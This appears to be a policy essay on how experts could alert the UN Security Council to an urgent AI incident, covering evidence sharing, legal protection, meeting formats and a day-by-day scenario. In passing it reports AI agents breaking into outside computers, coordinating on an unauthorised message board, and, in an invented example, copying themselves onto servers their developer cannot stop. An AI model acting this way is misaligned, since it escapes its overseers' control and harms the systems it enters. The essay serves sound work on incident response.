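Evidence of what an AI system has done can be shared more widely than details of how it did it. Logs showing that an AI agent entered outside computers, with times and places, can go to many people, but the prompt or software flaw behind the break-in should go to very few, because someone could use it to repeat the attack. It is harder to decide who should receive network addresses and other traces that would help a defender recognise the agent. These are useful only if they spread fast, so national cybersecurity agencies should normally get them on the first day.

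One page is enough for an ambassador if it explains what happened, whether it is still happening, who else has checked the claim and what would prove the warning wrong. The specialists the ambassador phones will want the raw files. A full record, like the one Hugging Face made of the July intrusion, lets an outsider test a claim line by line.

A second team, preferably one with nothing to gain if the warning is true, should see the evidence before any diplomat does. Several governments run institutes that test frontier AI, and an ambassador can persuade colleagues much more easily if one of these institutes has observed the same thing. But a full replication might take too long if the danger is urgent, so a short note from the second team confirming that the logs look genuine may have to be enough at first.

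The expert should also avoid accusing a state unless the evidence clearly points to one. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains why governments are slow to name a culprit after a cyberattack. The evidence is often spread over several countries, and tracing an operation to a device may not reveal who ordered it. Many states want strong technical and legal grounds before they publicly blame another state. A warning about an accident can avoid most of these problems, because specialists can check whether a certain model is running on certain servers, and whether its developer can stop it, without deciding who is responsible under international law.

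### Confidentiality and legal protection

Employees of AI companies are usually bound by confidentiality agreements, and outside evaluators often sign similar ones to get access to a model. An invitation from a Council member does not release them from these agreements. Giving controlled technical information to foreign diplomats could also break export-control law, even if the diplomats have promised to keep it secret.

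Whistleblower laws tend to protect reports to particular recipients. California's 2025 frontier AI law protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. It does not list foreign missions or the UN as recipients. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further in one respect, since it can protect someone who goes public about a breach of EU law that may pose an imminent danger to the public interest. The expert should call a lawyer on the first day to find out whether either law covers them.

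It is usually safest to tell the company first, then the national authority, and only then a Council member. An expert who has already reported to an authority can also defend later steps more easily, because the authority had a chance to act.

Sometimes someone else can present the same facts with less legal risk. Hugging Face had records of the July intrusion from its own computers, so it presumably did not need OpenAI's permission to publish them. An engineer with confidential knowledge might therefore help a victim find the evidence in its own logs. The engineer would still need legal advice, but the diplomats would hear from someone who was free to answer questions.

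### Which government to ask

The company's home government is usually the best place to start. It can question the company's managers within hours and may be able to order them to shut a system down, while the Council would need a binding resolution to require anything. But a government may want to protect an important company or avoid embarrassment.

An expert should ask that government both whether it will act on the warning and whether it would object if another state told the Council, because the answers may differ. President Donald Trump said on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But two months earlier, his Treasury secretary had proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents. American officials might act quickly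 on a warning and still dislike a Council meeting about it.

If the home government stalls, an elected member is the next choice, because it can convene an Arria-formula meeting without anyone's permission. Its past behaviour is a good guide to whether it will listen. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security with the support of Denmark, France and Greece, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Slovenia's term ended that day, and Denmark and Greece leave at the end of 2026, after which France will be the only one of the four with a seat. Latvia, which held the November debate on AI and drones, stays until the end of 2027.

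The Council presidency matters less for an Arria-formula meeting, but a great deal for the formats the president organises. An expert who wants to use one of those formats should find out who is president this month and who will be next month. Late in the month, talking to both may be quicker.

A state that has suffered harm can be a strong ally even without a seat on the Council. Australia could have been one after the June intrusion into its Medicare statistics service, even though OpenAI reported no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It could have written to the Council under Article 35 or offered to co-host a meeting with a Council member. Other governments would have found it harder to dismiss the subject as speculation if a victim had described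 what happened to its own database.

The Secretary-General can also raise a danger with the Council under Article 99. According to the Center on International Cooperation, António Guterres named runaway AI one of "three existential threats" days before the General Assembly opened in September. He might have been receptive to an AI warning, but he leaves office on 31 December.

### Choosing a format

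A Council member can pass on an urgent warning in four main ways.

| Format | How soon | Who hears the expert | Record | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed consultations, under "other matters" | About a day | Nobody directly, because a Council member passes on the warning | No formal record | Nobody, once a member decides to speak |
| Closed Arria-formula meeting | Hours to a few days | Members that choose to come, and invited guests | None, unless the convenor writes a summary | Nobody, though members can stay away |
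| Informal interactive dialogue | Probably several days | Council members, normally with the president in the chair | None | The president in practice, and probably any member that objects strongly |
| Formal briefing | Nine days for Ebola in 2014 and for AI in 2026; sooner if members agree | All fifteen members and usually the public | Full transcript | Seven members that vote no or abstain |

In most emergencies the expert should ask for both closed consultations and a closed Arria-formula meeting. The convenor can raise the matter in consultations the next day and invite members to question the expert at the Arria-formula meeting soon afterwards. Neither step depends on a permanent member's goodwill. The main risk is that some missions will send a junior diplomat or nobody, so the convenor should phone the other ambassadors and, if it takes no extra time, find a co-host from a different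 political camp.

An informal interactive dialogue looks well suited to technical warnings, since members can question an outsider in private and the president's role gives the event more weight. Members held one on AI on 2 September 2026. According to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, also titled *Aware but Unwired*, it dealt with practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. Three weeks later, the same fifteen members discussed loss of control in public. Swapping the two formats would have made more sense for a frank exchange about the July intrusion, since Altman could have answered detailed questions more freely in private and the discussion of AI tools for mediators did not need to be confidential.

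But a dialogue depends on the president, and members held only eight in 2025. An expert should ask for one if the president is already sympathetic, but otherwise should not spend a day trying to get it.

A formal briefing takes longer to arrange, partly because members usually prepare national statements for it. Security Council Report had announced South Korea's AI meeting by 29 August 2025, at least 26 days before it took place. But that meeting was planned in advance, and members can meet much sooner when they want to.

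Formal meetings are worth the extra effort when the expert needs governments to commit themselves in public. They also help if a company or a government is denying the facts, because the UN publishes a transcript of what the expert said under the expert's name. But an engineer whose employer may sue has reason to avoid a formal meeting because of that transcript.

### What to ask for

MSF's appeals on Ebola were easy to answer because they named things that governments already had. An AI expert should also ask for things that governments already have. Each member could have its cybersecurity agency look for the listed traces that night, and could name one official to take calls from the other members. Governments whose companies host copies of the system could ask those companies to save the logs and then disconnect it. The developer's home state could tell the other members what it knows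 about the cause.

None of these steps needs a vote or a new rule. The measures speakers proposed on 23 September, such as common reporting standards, would help before the next incident but could not stop one under way.

The expert can also ask the developer to suspend a model or a training run. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Sam Altman told the Council OpenAI had slowed its AI development before and would do so again. A diplomat could quote that to Altman if he argues, as companies often have, that competition makes slowing down impossible.

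If the expert wants a public text, a joint statement by a few willing members is the quickest, because the other members do not have to agree to it. The Slovenian statement of December 2025 is a model, although it dealt with AI in general. A press statement or a resolution would usually take longer, and negotiating one in the first days could distract diplomats from practical help. Having a draft of two or three sentences ready on the first day makes any of these easier.

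### An example, day by day

Suppose that on a Monday a university team finds that an AI agent made by an American company has copied itself onto 40 rented servers in several countries. The company cannot stop the copies, and their number doubles every three days. This case and the times marked as assumed are invented.

| Day | What happens | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team saves its logs, calls the company, a lawyer and its own government's cybersecurity agency | Assumed |
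| 1 | A second team confirms the logs; the team's government tells the United States | Assumed |
| 2 | The ambassador of an elected member agrees to help and sends out invitations | Assumed |
| 3 | The ambassador raises the matter in closed consultations | Working methods: a day's notice where possible |
| 4 | The team briefs members by video in a closed Arria-formula meeting, and nine members then ask for a formal meeting | Notice observed: two concept notes in 2024 came a day before the meeting. Signatures assumed |
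| 13 | The Council holds the formal meeting and adopts a text that members have already negotiated | Observed: nine days from proposal to meeting and resolution on Ebola in 2014 |

At the assumed rate of growth, there would be about 100 copies on day 4 and 800 on day 13. OpenAI's agents were active at Hugging Face for five days in July. If this incident also lasted five days, members would hear about it in closed consultations and at the Arria-formula meeting before it ended, but the formal meeting would take place more than a week afterward.

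The formal part could also go much more slowly. In March 2020 Estonia proposed a press statement on COVID-19. The Council first met on the pandemic 22 days after that proposal and adopted a resolution 105 days after it. The same delays after day 4 would put the meeting on day 26, when there would be about 16,000 copies, and the resolution on day 109. The comparison is rough because Estonia had not asked for quite the same thing, but it gives an idea of how long a quarrel between permanent members can delay the Council.

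The beginning of the timetable is its least certain part. The table allows two days to find and persuade an ambassador, but 81 days passed between MSF's June warning and the American proposal for a Council meeting. A stranger's email about rogue software could easily sit in a mission's general inbox for a week. Laboratories and evaluators can save more time at this stage than at any later one by getting to know a few missions before anything goes wrong and agreeing on a phone number that somebody answers at night.

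### Reasons members may hesitate

The Council has no technical staff of its own to check an AI warning, and the members who heard Ian Henderson in 2020 had nobody in the room to judge his calculations. Their governments do have specialists, and an expert can send them the evidence through the missions before the meeting. The evidence should include something that each government can look for on its own networks. China is unlikely to accept an American agency's word about an American model, or the reverse, but both countries could search for the same traffic and compare what they found.

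Many leading AI companies are based in the United States and China, and each country can veto a resolution. But neither can veto a meeting or stop other governments from searching their own networks. A convenor should probably invite the company's home state to give its account early in the meeting. The state might decline, but if it accepts, it will give the other governments some information and find it harder to call the whole event an attack.

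A narrow request about one system on certain servers should reassure Council members more than a speech on the future of AI would. American officials object mainly to global rules, and they would have trouble objecting to notification in itself because they have already agreed to exchange incident notices with China. Other members worry about losing access to technology. Roytburg reports that Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

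A warning to the Council could spread dangerous knowledge if it includes technical details. Whatever an expert tells the fifteen missions, even in a closed meeting, may reach fifteen capitals and their intelligence services, including those of rival states. The expert can describe the effects to everyone and give the method only to the specialists who need it to build a defence.

Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in December 2026, after their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and will not publish their methods (Constantin, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, 2026). Without those details, the public had to guess how bad the problem was. In a notice on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting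 sensitive information, but on the same day it joined two other federal bodies in a statement that found no immediate and widespread threat (*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found*, The Rupture Brief, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. An expert who has to withhold the details should at least agree with the governments involved on one public sentence about how urgent the danger is.

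Finally, members may suspect the expert's motives, as many people suspected those of the company heads in September. An expert can reduce this suspicion by stating at the start who funds the work and by leaving policy proposals out of an emergency briefing. Bringing someone from a competitor or a victim who has seen the same evidence would help even more.

### The five gaps in *Aware but Unwired*

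The Center on International Cooperation's paper treats these difficulties as faults in how the Council works. It names five gaps and suggests remedies that match them fairly closely.

| Gap | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| The Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI risks | Hold recurring briefings on AI |
| Members do not consistently consider AI when they deal with particular countries | Include AI risks in the analysis of each country |
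| Existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI | Use expert bodies more to monitor violations that involve technology |
| It is unclear when a danger from AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter | Clarify how AI relates to such findings and to the measures that may follow |
| The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI in its own work | Use AI tools more in conflict prevention and peace operations, with safeguards |

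Recurring briefings would probably help most in an emergency. Diplomats who had heard about AI agents every few months could discuss what one had done without first being told what an agent is. In 2025, Slovenia's president asked for regular briefings, so the idea has some support. These briefings would follow a calendar, so someone would still have to call an extra one when the danger could not wait.

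The gap on Article 39 is real but may be less urgent than it looks. The Council had no established doctrine on epidemics in 2014, yet members agreed within days to call Ebola a threat to the peace, because two extra words satisfied Russia. Permanent members might find it harder to agree in advance on a general rule about AI, since it could later apply to their own companies.

The paper's discussion of attribution mainly concerns conflict, in which a state or armed group may use AI to hide its role. An accident like the one in July raises a simpler factual question, provided the developer cooperates. If the developer does not cooperate, the Council's existing expert bodies would be of little use, because most of them have other purposes, such as monitoring sanctions.

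The NYU Center on International Cooperation prefers to adapt existing tools because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new formal body. It writes that the Council already has most of the mechanisms but lacks the political will to change them. It also suggests that the least disputed place to begin may be using AI in the Council's own peace work, which was roughly the subject of the 2 September dialogue. This advice is sensible for getting fifteen governments to agree on something, but it helps least when someone has an urgent warning.

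The paper also argues that Council debates matter even when members adopt nothing. When governments keep repeating phrases such as "meaningful human control", they may create customary international law, which arises from what states do and what they believe the law requires. This would take years, but it could make reckless behaviour harder to defend. However, the United States and Russia have both used the debates to reject outside control of AI.

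Security Council Report had suggested a more practical step in March 2026, months before the Hugging Face intrusion. It recommended an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, and the Council's group of that name first met in November. It also wanted the UN Secretariat to keep a collection of wording on technology that members had already accepted. Negotiators need such wording when they are in a hurry, as in 2020, when they saved the COVID-19 resolution by pointing to a text the General Assembly had adopted earlier.

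### Routes that skip the Council

Scientists may find it more natural to turn to the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel can publish more than its annual report, and in September it released a brief on agents. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the brief described the unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents had used to coordinate. But the brief appeared after the intrusion was over, and the panel cannot make a company switch anything off.

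The panel would be more useful for assessing the evidence behind a warning. An expert could ask one or two of its members to review the evidence while a mission arranges a meeting, and the convenor could then invite one of them to speak. France did something similar when it invited Yoshua Bengio. Diplomats from rival countries might trust a scientist from a UN panel more than a specialist from either government. However, the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and might not be available at a day's notice.

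The United States and China have chosen a much narrower arrangement. In the week of the September briefing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. A few days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments confirmed that they had agreed on a channel (Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). They also agreed to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term for AI, super intelligence, while the Chinese text uses "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com (2026), *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

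In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes found that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who had argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side might still mistake a technical accident for an attack. When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the channel.

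A private expert can use this channel only by first convincing one of the two governments, which may not want to tell its main rival about a fault in its best technology. But if an American AI agent were loose in Chinese networks, a call from Washington within the hour could keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. No Council format is that fast. The channel leaves out the other 191 UN member states, so Australia would not have learned through it about the intrusion into its health statistics.

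The simplest alternative is to tell a government directly, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses in cryptography. According to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". US agencies issued their warning on 2 December, and three days later the companies confirmed that it referred to their findings. It is unclear whether any state then asked the Council to take up the matter. A member could have raised it in closed consultations without leaving a public record.

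Direct notice was probably the better choice for this kind of danger. The weaknesses had always existed and would do harm only if someone exploited them, so a few weeks of secrecy protected people. Newer encryption standards based on different mathematics also offered a remedy. Both companies now plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The NSA, unlike the Council, also employs cryptographers who could check the claim.

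Unlike most experts, the two companies could also reach senior officials easily and had little reason to hide a flaw in other people's mathematics. An employee reporting a fault in the employer's own model might have to start with a public tip line. An AI system already spreading through several countries does harm while officials discuss what to disclose.

Direct notice also gives one government a head start. The NSA protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes, and an unpublished weakness in encryption helps it do both. The companies will not publish exact dates for their discoveries, according to The Rupture Brief, so other countries cannot tell how long the United States knew before they did. Where the law allows it, an expert can avoid this by telling a second government on the same day.
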